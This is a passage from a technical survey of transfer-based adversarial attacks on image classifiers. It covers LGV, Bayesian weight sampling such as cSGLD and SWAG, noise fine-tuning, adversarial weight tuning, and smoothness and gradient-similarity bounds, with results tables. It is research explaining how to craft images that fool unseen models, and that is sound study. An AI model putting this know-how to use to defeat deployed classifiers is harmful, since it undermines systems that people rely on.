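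LGV roughly triples the average success rate, from 23% to 71%. It also beats every combination of four established ways to strengthen an attack: momentum, random image resizing, random changes inside the network, and giving more weight to gradients that pass through a ResNet's skip connections. The margin was smallest against Inception v3, where the best combination reached 23.6%. Adding momentum and random resizing to LGV raised its success rate against that model to 45.4%. Adding the skip-connection method lowered LGV's success rate to 86.9% against ResNet-50 but raised it to 31.7% against Inception v3.

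*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), an independent comparison of nine attacks, found more mixed results. It measured the target's error rate, which includes mistakes the target makes without an attack. LGV was the strongest attack against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, with an error rate of 98.4%. Against ordinary ImageNet networks it came fifth, with 63.1%, while Admix, which mixes in parts of other images, reached 71.1%. The rankings partly reflect differences between surrogates, because Fenaux and colleagues followed each original paper's choice of surrogate where they could.

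They also found that LGV can turn a poor starting network into a good surrogate. When the surrogate was the most robust of their defended CIFAR-10 networks, LGV caused an error rate of 95.5% on ordinary targets, compared with 32.8% for the next-best attack. They suggest that ten epochs of training on ordinary images at a high learning rate erase the network's robustness.

Two other papers use LGV as a baseline for their own methods. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), LGV with a ResNet-18 surrogate averages 79.2% over six CIFAR-10 targets at 4/255. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), it averages 45.2% over ten ImageNet targets at 8/255, even though the attack uses five of the collected networks per step. Rates for individual targets range from 12.6% to 93.8%, so LGV's average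 depends heavily on which targets a paper includes.

### The misalignment hypothesis

Gubri and colleagues propose the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis to explain why collecting networks around one minimum would help against a target that reached a different one. It adapts the usual argument that a wide minimum is safer than a narrow one if the loss shifts slightly. They conjecture that the surrogate's and target's losses are also shifted copies of each other, as functions of the image rather than the weights. An attack moves the image towards a peak of the surrogate's loss, and if that peak is wide, the image should still have a high loss on the target.

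A toy case shows how this works. Suppose the attacker can change an image in only one way, by an amount $x$ between −4 and 4, and that the surrogate's loss has two triangular peaks:

- The narrow peak is at $x=-3$. It has a height of 10 and falls to zero at a distance of 0.5.
- The wide peak is at $x=3$. It has a height of 8 and falls to zero at a distance of 4.

An attack that maximizes the surrogate's loss chooses $x=-3$. Suppose the target's loss has the same shape, shifted right by 1. The target's narrow peak is at −2, so its loss at $x=-3$ is zero and the attack fails. At $x=3$, the image is a distance of 1 from the target's wide peak and the loss is $8\times(1-\tfrac14)=6$, so the surrogate's lower peak was the better choice.

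For a small shift $s$, the target's loss is $10-20s$ at the narrow peak's old position and $8-2s$ at the wide peak's. The narrow peak is therefore better only when $s$ is below $\tfrac19$, so flatness would not help if the surrogate and target were almost identical.

Gubri and colleagues expect the hypothesis to apply mainly when the two networks have the same or a similar architecture. The losses of two very different networks may differ in shape, not only by a shift. They also note that flatness can't always be good, because the flattest possible loss has no gradient for an attack to follow.

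To look for such a shift, they plotted the loss on planes in image space, each containing an original image, an adversarial image made with LGV and one made with the starting network, and averaged the plots over 500 images. The starting network's adversarial images were on a tall, sharp peak in the loss, while LGV's were in a wide region of high loss. The contours for a ResNet-50 target had much the same shape as LGV's but were shifted, as the hypothesis predicts.

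A slice shows only a tiny part of the space of images, and the positions of the adversarial images determine which part. Averaging the losses of 40 networks also smooths them automatically. The LGV average is a single network, so this smoothing doesn't affect it, and it also produced flatter peaks than the starting network.

Other work supports the link between wide peaks and transfer more directly, by changing the attack instead of the surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports that penalizing large gradients near the adversarial image makes both I-FGSM and its momentum version transfer much better. The theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* adds that flatness helps if the difference between surrogate and target is under control, which fits the toy case. According to *Beyond Deceptive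 Flatness* (2025), some regions only seem flat, and adversarial images there still overfit to the surrogate. The paper proposes also checking how the loss gradients change around the image.

### Flatness in the weights

The hypothesis is about peaks in the space of images, but LGV changes the weights, so Gubri and colleagues also measured sharpness in weight space. The last column of the table gives the average rise in the loss when they moved the weights a distance of 100 in a random direction.

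| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise in loss at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 |
| Individual LGV networks | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 |
| LGV average | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 |

The measures give the same order and roughly similar sizes. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the traces would imply average rises in loss of 0.36 for the LGV average, 0.84 for the individual networks and 3.2 for the starting network, given a ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights. The measured rise for the LGV average is close to this estimate, but the starting network's loss rises about twice as much as its trace implies.

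A distance of 100 is 250 times the radius of 0.4 in l-SAM. But SAM moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, while the loss barely changes along almost any random direction in a space with millions of dimensions.

Individual LGV networks also have flatter peaks in image space than the starting network, but sharper ones than the LGV average. Yet none of the 40 was consistently a better surrogate than the starting network, which generally did better. Gubri concludes that flatness alone cannot explain LGV's success.

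The individual networks may be weak because of the high learning rate. In ordinary training, transfer jumps after the rate drops, as the weights come down from the walls of the loss valley. Every LGV network was collected while the rate was still high, so it is probably still on a wall, where the loss is high even if the curvature is low. Averaging 40 of them cancels much of the bouncing between the walls and gives a point nearer the floor, much as a drop in the rate would. If this explanation is right, a good surrogate needs a loss that is low as well as flat.

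This could explain why the average is so much better than its parts, but not why the full set is better still. LGV beats its own average by 11 to 27 points against seven of the eight targets and by 13 against the other, Inception v3, where it doubles the success rate. A simple approximation predicts no such gap. For weights close to the average, the image gradient of network $k$ is roughly

$$\nabla_x L(x,y;w_k)\approx\nabla_x L(x,y;\bar w)+J\,(w_k-\bar w),$$

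where the matrix $J$ describes how the image gradient changes as the weights change. The differences $w_k-\bar w$ add up to zero, so the mean gradient of the 40 networks should equal the gradient of the LGV average. The large gap in success suggests that the approximation leaves out something important to the attack.

A likely explanation is that the attack overfits. In fifty steps on one set of weights, I-FGSM can find a narrow peak that only that network has, and Gubri and colleagues found that the LGV average produces adversarial images in sharper regions of the loss than the full set does. The toy case can be extended to three surrogates with the same two peaks, shifted by −1, 0 and 1. At $x=-3$, only one of them has a high loss, and the mean is about 3.3. At $x=3$, the losses are 6, 8 and 6, with a mean of about 6.7. The wide peak is therefore the better target for an attack on all three,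 even though an attack on any one of them alone would have ended at a narrow peak.

### Which directions in weight space matter

Gubri and colleagues tested whether the gain comes only from having many slightly different networks in a flat region. They added random noise to the LGV average (fifth column of the results table), which raised the average success rate from 50% to 56%, while LGV reached 71%. The directions in which the collected networks differ must therefore be better than random ones.

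Those directions, the 40 differences $w_k-\bar w$, span a subspace of at most 39 dimensions out of 25.6 million. Random mixtures of the same differences, added to the average, reached 96.0% against ResNet-50 and 23.5% against Inception v3, close to LGV's own results. The particular 40 networks are therefore not special, and the subspace seems to contain many networks that work well together as surrogates.

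To find out which parts of it matter, Gubri and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the 40 networks differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ next most, and so on. For each network, they kept only its differences from the LGV average along the first $C$ directions, then attacked the resulting set. With $C=0$, all 40 networks become the LGV average, and with every direction included, the set is LGV itself.

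Against a ResNet-50 target, each direction's contribution was almost proportional to its share of the variation among the networks. If the first direction accounted for 20% of the variation, it should supply about 20% of the gain from the average's 84.9% to LGV's 95.4%, or about two points. Against Inception v3, each direction contributed about the same amount, however much the networks varied along it. The gain there was 13 points across 39 directions, so the first would add about a third of a point. The results for DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell in between.

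So the directions in which training moves the weights most are especially useful against networks of the same design. This fits the expectation that misalignment is simpler between similar networks. For Inception v3, variety seems to help more generally, and how far the weights move in a direction is a poor predictor of how useful that direction is.

They also ran LGV on a separately trained ResNet-50, took its 40 differences, and added them to the first network's LGV average. The table gives success rates (%) for this and related surrogates.

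| Centre | Added differences | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV average | Its own | 95.4 | 69.7 | 25.4 |
| LGV average | From another network | 94.3 | 62.2 | 18.7 |
| LGV average | Random noise | 90.4 | 50.0 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary network | From another network, halved | 73.3 | 32.6 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary network | Random noise | 60.8 | 23.1 | 6.8 |

The borrowed differences beat random noise in every case but were less effective than the network's own. They also helped an ordinary network, but only when scaled down. At full size they did 33 points worse, on average, than at half size. The best random noise for an ordinary network was likewise half as large as for the LGV average. Flatness here therefore determines how far the weights can move before the networks stop being useful.

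It is surprising that borrowed differences work, because two networks trained from different random starting weights end up with their internal units in different orders. A change that suits a unit in one network therefore alters an unrelated unit in the other, so whatever carries over must be less specific to individual units. The borrowed differences may work because they preserve how much each layer changes during training relative to the others. The random noise doesn't preserve this, because it has the same size for every weight. Noise scaled separately for each layer would be a fairer comparison. If it worked as well as the borrowed differences, the precise directions would matter less than the subspace experiments suggest.

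Gubri suggests instead that the subspace covers weights that SGD is likely to reach, so a target trained with SGD is more likely to resemble networks there than networks in a random subspace. This can't literally apply to Inception v3, whose weights don't correspond to those of a ResNet-50. It is more plausible as a claim about behaviour, that the collected networks may vary in the ways separately trained networks tend to vary. If so, collecting networks from several separate runs should add variety that a single run lacks. LGV did become more effective as Gubri applied it to more independently trained starting networks, from one up to five.

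## Sampling surrogate weights from a distribution

An attacker who treats the target's weights as a random draw can also sample surrogate weights from an explicit probability distribution. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues developed this Bayesian view of transfer in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), two years before LGV.

### The target as a random draw

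They assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training images but not its weights. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random batches, so two runs with identical settings give different networks. A posterior distribution describes what the attacker knows about the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the probability of weights $w$ given training data $D$ is

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w).$$

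The factor $p(D\mid w)$ is high for weights that fit the training labels. The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights were plausible before training. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, implies a Gaussian prior centered at zero with variance $1/(N\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. With 50,000 images and $\lambda=0.0005$, the prior's standard deviation is 0.2.

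The best perturbation minimizes the average probability that the possible targets give to the true class. Nobody can compute an integral over millions of weights, so the attacker draws $M$ sets of weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from the posterior and averages over those:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\int p(y\mid x+\delta,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x+\delta,w_i).$$

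An ordinary transfer attack is the case $M=1$, with the surrogate's final weights as the only sample.

In practice, attacks raise the average loss instead, which can favor a different perturbation. Suppose one perturbation makes two possible target networks assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, and another makes both assign it 0.2. The second perturbation gives the lower average probability and probably fools both networks, but the first gives the higher average cross-entropy loss (4.7 against 1.6) because one badly fooled network dominates the average. Gubri and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using one sampled network per step, since the sign in I-FGSM discards the size of each network's gradient.

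The argument assumes that SGD behaves roughly like sampling from the posterior. Gubri and colleagues cite evidence for this but concede that nobody has proved it. Training many networks from scratch doesn't depend on this assumption, because it repeats the process that produced the target. Gubri and colleagues accept that such an ensemble would be the best surrogate for a known architecture if computation were unlimited, so the practical reason to sample from the posterior is that it takes less computation.

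If the attacker doesn't know the architecture either, then by the same reasoning they should average over candidate architectures, weighting each by how well it explains the training data. Gubri and colleagues instead give the candidates equal weight.

### Weight noise and the input gradient

The simplest distribution adds Gaussian noise to the surrogate's finished weights $\hat w$, giving $w=\hat w+u$, where the entries of $u$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. By the same first-order approximation as for LGV's collected networks, small noise adds a term $J\,u$ to the image gradient, where $J$ describes how that gradient changes with the weights. This term averages to zero over many draws, so an attack that averaged the gradient over enough draws before each step would gain nothing from the noise.

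With one draw per step, the result is different because I-FGSM uses only signs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for one pixel value and $J_i$ the matching row of $J$. The noise adds a random term to $g_i$ with standard deviation $s_i=\sigma\|J_i\|$, so the sign flips with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|g_i|}{s_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $|g_i|$ is twice $s_i$, the sign flips in about 2% of draws and the pixel moves almost as usual. If $|g_i|$ is a fifth of $s_i$, it flips in 42% of draws. Most steps then cancel, and the pixel moves on average only 16% as far. Noise therefore holds back the pixels whose gradient sign depends on the exact weights, and a separately trained target seems least likely to agree with the surrogate about those.

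This can't be the whole story. Averaging more networks before taking the sign should weaken the effect, yet *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* reports that sampling more networks at each step raises success. The second-order term doesn't average out. Including it, the mean loss over the noise is about

$$L(x,y;\hat w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x),$$

where $H(x)$ is the Hessian with respect to the weights for that one image. An averaged attack therefore also favors images on which random changes to the weights raise the loss further.

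### Langevin sampling

Noise around one network explores only its immediate surroundings. Gubri and colleagues sample more widely with cyclical stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which adds noise to the training updates:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w U(w)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,z.$$

Here $U$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, meaning the loss summed over the training images plus the weight-decay penalty, and $z$ is standard normal noise drawn anew at each update. Each update estimates the gradient from a batch. The noise stops the weights from settling at a minimum, and if the learning rate is small enough, they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

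For a single weight with $U=\tfrac12cw^2$, Langevin samples spread around the minimum with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt c$, which is 0.1 when the curvature $c$ is 100 and 1 when it is 1. The samples therefore spread far in flat directions and very little in sharp ones, while simple Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions.

A plain Langevin run can stay near one minimum for a long time. The cyclical version repeatedly raises the learning rate, which lets the weights move to a new region. It then lowers the rate, adds the noise and saves a network at the end of each of the last few epochs of the cycle. Snapshot ensembles use a similar cycle but save one network per cycle and add no noise.

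Six cycles of 50 epochs gave 30 networks on CIFAR-10, and five cycles of 45 epochs gave 15 on ImageNet. The noise adds less than 0.02% to the computation per epoch. As in LGV, each attack step uses only one of the networks.

### Success rates and savings in compute

The table gives success rates (%) when the surrogate and target share an architecture, which is ResNet-50 on ImageNet and PreResNet110 on CIFAR-10. The attack is I-FGSM with 50 steps and a budget of 4/255.

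| Surrogate | ImageNet | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 57.8 | 130 | 77.6 | 300 |
| Two networks | 74.3 | 260 | 84.8 | 600 |
| cSGLD samples | 90.8 | 225 | 92.7 | 300 |
| Five networks | 92.8 | 650 | 94.8 | 1,500 |
| Fifteen networks | 98.3 | 1,950 | 97.8 | 4,500 |

By interpolation, the ImageNet samples are as effective as 4.3 independently trained networks, which would take 2.5 times as much compute to train. The CIFAR-10 samples are as effective as 3.8 networks, which would take 3.8 times as much. Fifteen independently trained networks still do better on both datasets, as the theory predicts.

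The paper's largest gain, 83 points, is misleading. It was measured on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a version of I-FGSM that limits the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel. About 91% of the ordinary network's gradients were shorter than $10^{-8}$, the attack software's numerical tolerance, compared with 11% for the sampled networks. Much of the gain is therefore probably due to the attack failing to start on the ordinary network. With the usual limit on each pixel, the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny gradient is usable, and the gain for the same pair of architectures was 20 points. On ImageNet, only about 0.1% of gradients vanish for either kind of surrogate, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

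Sampling also helps against other architectures. With 135 epochs of training for each, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with cSGLD samples raised success from 32.2% to 65.2% against ResNeXt-50, from 23.4% to 61.5% against DenseNet-121 and from 12.6% to 31.1% against EfficientNet-B0. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the way one architecture's weights vary is informative about how another's vary. MNASNet, a small network designed for phones, is an exception as a surrogate, because its samples did worse than an ordinary MNASNet against a MNASNet target (25.3% compared with 29.2%).

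The advantage is also small on CIFAR-10 when the architectures differ a lot. Against VGG19, PreResNet110 samples reached 24.3%, compared with 21.0% for one ordinary network and 35.6% for four. The four networks took four times as much training, but cycles within one run evidently produce less variety than separate runs.

Sampling combines well with changes to the attack itself. Randomly resizing the image between steps raised the success rate of attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 against EfficientNet-B0 to 32.6%, about the same as cSGLD alone. Combining the two raised it to 53.5%.

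On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose both when a new cycle began and as the attack added networks from within a cycle. The rate was 76.6% at the first cycle, 81.6% at the start of the second cycle and 87.2% at the end of the second. On ImageNet, the improvement came mainly from new cycles, so sampling several minima seems to matter more there than sampling one minimum thoroughly.

### Gaussians fitted to the training path

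SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a cheaper way to get samples. It continues training at a constant learning rate, as SWA does, and fits a Gaussian to the weights along the way. The mean is the SWA average, and the covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{SWAG}}=\tfrac12\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right).$$

The diagonal part records how much each weight varied on its own, and the low-rank part records which weights varied together. A weight that took the values 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 therefore gets more noise than one that stayed at 0.30. LGV reuses the networks it collected, whereas SWAG can draw as many new ones as the attack needs. Each new network must have its batch normalization statistics recomputed.

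Gubri and colleagues fitted SWAG on ImageNet in ten extra epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001, one-fiftieth of LGV's. SWAG was efficient on both datasets, but on ImageNet it did worse than cSGLD and snapshot ensembles. They took this to suggest that the minima of a larger dataset differ more from each other, so a Gaussian around one minimum misses more of that variety.

### Fine-tuning for noisy weights

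Qizhang Li, Yiwen Guo and colleagues, in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, nevertheless got very high success rates by sampling networks near a single one. They begin by adding equally strong noise to every weight of a finished surrogate, which needs no further training. The attack draws a fresh set of networks at each step, as if the ensemble were infinitely large, and using more networks works better.

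Noise can also damage the surrogate, so they offer an optional fine-tuning stage that moves $\hat w$ to where noisy copies still classify well. Ideally it would minimize the average training loss over the noise, but that requires many copies of the network for every update. They minimize the worst loss within a confidence region of the noise instead, since this is at least as high as the average there. To first order, the worst change, $\Delta w^*$, is SAM's uphill step, here with length $\lambda$. The gradient for the update is then $\nabla_w L(\hat w)+H\,\Delta w^*$. They estimate the product with the Hessian from a second gradient a short way uphill:

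$$H\,\Delta w^*\approx\frac1\gamma\left[\nabla_w L(\hat w+\gamma\,\Delta w^*)-\nabla_w L(\hat w)\right].$$

On ImageNet, $\lambda$ is 1 and the second gradient is taken at a distance of 0.1, so the update extrapolates the change in gradient over that distance by a factor of ten. If the loss were quadratic, this would be SAM with a radius of 1. The default radius is 0.05, and l-SAM uses 0.4.

This step is only loosely linked to the noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.009 on each of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights has a total length of about 30. A region containing most of the noise would need a radius of about 30, but Li, Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2. They tune $\lambda$ like any other setting, and attack success drops sharply if it is too large.

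Fine-tuning did make noisy copies better classifiers. The worst of 100 sampled networks had a test accuracy of 90.6% before fine-tuning and 91.9% after.

The next table gives I-FGSM success rates (%) as each part of the method is added. The CIFAR-10 column averages six targets at 4/255, with a ResNet-18 surrogate. Each ImageNet column is for a single target at 8/255, with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 average | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
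|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.1 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
| Equal noise | 57.4 | 66.7 | 31.0 |
| Equal noise, fine-tuned | 79.0 | 93.5 | 51.0 |
| SWAG and noise, fine-tuned | 83.4 | 97.7 | 73.2 |

Adding noise alone improves the surrogate with little extra computation, in line with the weight-noise baseline in the LGV experiments, and fine-tuning improves it further. The last row is harder to interpret because the SWAG version fine-tunes at a learning rate of 0.05, compared with 0.001 for the version without SWAG, and also averages the weights. LGV uses the same high rate, and averaging the weights of its networks already produces a much better surrogate, so the shape of the noise may account for only part of the gain from SWAG. Dropping the low-rank part of the covariance made almost no difference, so it seems enough to know how far each weight varies, without knowing which weights vary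 together.

Their best-known result is on ImageNet, where the full method averaged 91.3% over ten convolutional targets at 8/255, about 19 points above the next best, LGV, at 72.3%. On CIFAR-10 the lead was only about four points, 83.4% against 79.2%. On seven of the ImageNet targets, their sampled ResNet-50 averaged 92.2%, compared with 46.6% for an ordinary ensemble of four different architectures.

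The lead over LGV depends on the test. The follow-up paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, ran LGV with five of its networks per step instead of one and included transformers among the targets. The lead in that test was 11 points (56.1% against 45.2%). On the four architectures that appear in both comparisons, the lead averaged 15.7 points in the original paper and 11.3 in the follow-up. The follow-up also took the target networks' weights from a different source, so the extra networks per step may not be the only reason for the smaller lead.

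The comparison with cSGLD needs a similar correction. At 4/255, Li, Guo and colleagues report 97.1% against a ResNet-50 target, compared with 78.7% for cSGLD. But the cSGLD figure comes from the 135-epoch run, and the 225-epoch run reached 90.8%. The gap is wider against EfficientNet-B0, at 61.2% compared with 31.1%, but no figure from the longer run is available for that target.

### Noise in the image as well

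The follow-up paper, by Li, Guo and a slightly larger group, adds random noise $e$ to the image as well as the weights. Their reasoning is that different networks preprocess the same image differently, so an attack should not rely on one exact input. At each step the attack maximizes

$$\frac1{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S}L(x+\delta+e_k,\,y;\,w_j),$$

with $M=S=5$. That makes 25 gradients per step, or 1,250 for a 50-step attack, where LGV and cSGLD normally use 50.

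Without fine-tuning, ordinary I-FGSM had an average success rate of 20.5% over ten ImageNet targets at 8/255. Adding noise to both the weights and the image raised this to 45.1%, 17 points higher than adding noise to the weights alone. Fitting the image noise to the perturbations from earlier steps, much as SWAG fits a Gaussian to earlier weights, raised it to 56.4%. This matches the earlier method with fine-tuning, although the attack itself takes more computation.

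The new fine-tuning objective also moves each training image uphill, by $e_i^*$, before lowering the loss. Its gradient has an extra term,

$$\nabla_w L+H_{ww}\,\Delta w^*+H_{wx}\,e_i^*,$$

where $H_{ww}$ is the ordinary Hessian and $H_{wx}$ describes how the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the image. With both kinds of fine-tuning, the full method averaged 75.2%, compared with 56.1% for the earlier one. This is a separate gain of 19 points, on top of the lead over LGV. It comes mostly from transformers and other targets unlike the surrogate: success against ViT-B rose from 24.0% to 58.2%, but against VGG-19 only from 97.1% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, where every target is convolutional, the gain was two points.

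An ablation separates the two fine-tuning terms. The table gives the best average success rate (%) for each combination.

| Terms in fine-tuning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 47.7 |
| Weights only | 55.6 |
| Image only | 74.3 |
| Both | 75.6 |

Most of the gain from the two terms comes from the image term. Once it is included, making the surrogate tolerate changes to its weights adds only about one point. With neither term, ten epochs of fine-tuning plus sampling already do slightly better than LGV, so the worst-case derivation explains less of the original method's success than one might expect.

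The paper compares the image term to adversarial training, since both lower the loss on images perturbed to increase it. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to Bayesian sampling. An attacker might get much of the gain from a single surrogate trained this way, but the ablation doesn't test that.

### Changing the weights during the attack

Random noise and fine-tuning both set the distribution of weights before the attack begins. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, Jiahao Chen, Zhou Feng and colleagues instead adjust the surrogate for each image during the attack. Their method, AWT, needs no training data.

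At each step, AWT adds the surrogate's loss on the current adversarial image $x'_t$ to its loss on the clean image, and treats the sum as something to minimize over the weights:

$$\min_w\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\left[L(x'_t,y;w+v)+L(x,y;w+v)\right].$$

AWT updates the surrogate's weights with one SAM update per attack step. Each update makes the surrogate slightly better at classifying the current adversarial image, so the next attack step has to overcome the improved version. A perturbation that relies on a quirk of the starting weights should lose its effect as those weights change. AWT restores the original surrogate after finishing each image.

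The attack step is nearly the same as in PGN, the attack from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. PGN computes 40 image gradients around the current image, so the two extra weight gradients add little computation. The table gives average success rates (%) over nine transformers at a budget of 16/255, four times that of the cSGLD experiments. NCS is another attack that looks for flat regions around the image.

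| Surrogate | PGN | NCS | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.2 | 41.3 | 42.0 |

AWT beats PGN by 5 to 9 points with every surrogate, so changing the weights helps. But with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AWT is barely better than NCS, which does not change the weights. Weight tuning also improves other attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and an Inception-v4 target, it added 5 points to random resizing and 19 to an attack that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales.

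*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) also argues against optimizing the perturbation alone, because this neglects how it interacts with the other variables in the attack.

The theory behind AWT is weaker than its results. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that some small change to the image can imitate any small change to the weights, but their proof only uses the fact that both changes barely affect the output, so leaving the image unchanged would satisfy it too. They also find that, across images, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image has a correlation of 0.93 with its size with respect to the weights. Both gradients contain the same factor, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, so their sizes would tend to be correlated even if flat weights did nothing to smooth the loss around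 an image.

They also propose a score that tests the Bayesian idea fairly directly. It measures how much the surrogate's output on an adversarial image changes when random noise is added to the weights, and a lower score should mean better transfer. Across 100 images from one attack setting, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with the effect on a VGG-16 target. The score is much worse at ranking attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and very small noise, it favored the momentum attack (0.193) over PGN (0.224), but momentum's success rate against the nine transformers averaged only 15%, compared with 53% for PGN. Small random changes to one network's weights evidently don't represent the range of targets an attacker might face very well, especially targets with other architectures.

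## The case for input smoothness and gradient agreement

Flatness and sampling both concern the surrogate's weights, but an attack changes the input image. Yechao Zhang, Shengshan Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that transfer depends mainly on two properties of the surrogate: its input smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. A training method can improve one and damage the other, which they think explains much of the conflicting advice on how to train a surrogate.

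Both properties had been studied before. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived three influences on transfer: the size of the target's gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's, and how much the surrogate's loss landscape varies. They tested these on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, and found that simpler surrogates typically transferred better. Miller and Vosoughi later used similarity and curvature to compare checkpoints from training runs, while Zhang and colleagues compare finished surrogates trained in different ways.

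### Measuring the two properties

They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over images:

$$\sigma_s=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2L_s(x,y)\right)\right].$$

This measure is like weight-space sharpness, but the derivatives are with respect to pixel values. A lower value means a smoother surrogate. If the eigenvalue is 10, moving the image a distance of 0.1 in the most curved direction changes the gradient by about 1.

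Whether a change of 1 matters depends on the size of the gradient. A gradient of length 5 still points in nearly the same direction afterward, but one of length 0.5 may point in a very different direction. Multiplying a surrogate's loss by 0.1 would divide the eigenvalue by ten without changing any step of I-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. A training method can therefore score as smoother just because it shrinks the gradients.

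They measure gradient similarity by the average cosine, as Miller and Vosoughi did. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.141 between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target. A small step along the surrogate's gradient therefore raises the target's loss about 14% as fast as a step along the target's own gradient. This is well above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine only about 0.02 away from zero.

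### A lower bound on transfer

Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues proved bounds on transfer that depend on these properties in *TRS* (2021), and Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower one. It concerns perturbations whose overall length is at most $\epsilon$, and it assumes that they fool the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Let $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ be the two networks' error rates on clean images, and let $S$ be the lowest cosine between their gradients on any image. The probability that both networks classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one wrongly is at least

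$$(1-\alpha)-(\gamma_s+\gamma_t)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_s(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_t}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_t}\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

The remaining two quantities are

$$c_s=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_s(x+\delta,y')-L_s(x,y)-\tfrac12\bar\sigma_s\epsilon^2}{\|\nabla_xL_s(x,y)\|_2},$$

$$c_t=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_t(x+\delta,y')-L_t(x,y)+\tfrac12\bar\sigma_t\epsilon^2}{\|\nabla_xL_t(x,y)\|_2},$$

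where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue on any image instead of the average.

The proof compares how far a perturbation moves the image along each model's gradient. Any perturbation that fools the surrogate must move the image at least $c_s$ along the surrogate's gradient, and moving it at least $c_t$ along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target. Because the two gradients point in different directions, the perturbation may move the image less far along the target's, by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$. The attack therefore transfers if $c_s - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ is at least $c_t$.

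The first two terms lower the bound if the attack often fails on the surrogate or if either network misclassifies many clean images. A smoother surrogate raises the bound by raising $c_s$. On a highly curved loss, a perturbation can fool the surrogate without moving far along its initial gradient, so its success is weak evidence that it will also fool the target.

The square root is the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1. It is 0 when their cosine is 1, about 0.45 when it is 0.9, and 1 when it is 0.5. In the most favourable case, the attack always fools the surrogate, neither network errs on clean images, $c_s$ takes its maximum value of $\epsilon$, and $c_t$ is close to zero. The bound then simplifies to $1-\sqrt{2-2S}$, which guarantees transfer rates of at least 100%, about 55% and 0% for those three cosines.

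The bound is negative when the cosine is below 0.5, so it guarantees nothing. The average cosine of 0.141 between ResNet18 and VGG16 would give −31%, and the actual bound is lower because it uses the lowest cosine on any image. Yet attacks from the ResNet18 surrogate fooled VGG16 42.3% of the time at 4/255. The bound can help in choosing which properties to measure, but not in estimating how much they matter for real networks.

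The proof also has a gap, because it uses the curvature at some point between the clean image and the perturbed one, but Zhang and colleagues define $\bar\sigma$ only on clean images. *TRS* avoids this gap by using a single constant $\beta$ that limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere. However, most image networks contain units whose slope jumps at zero, so the networks' gradients jump and no finite $\beta$ exists.

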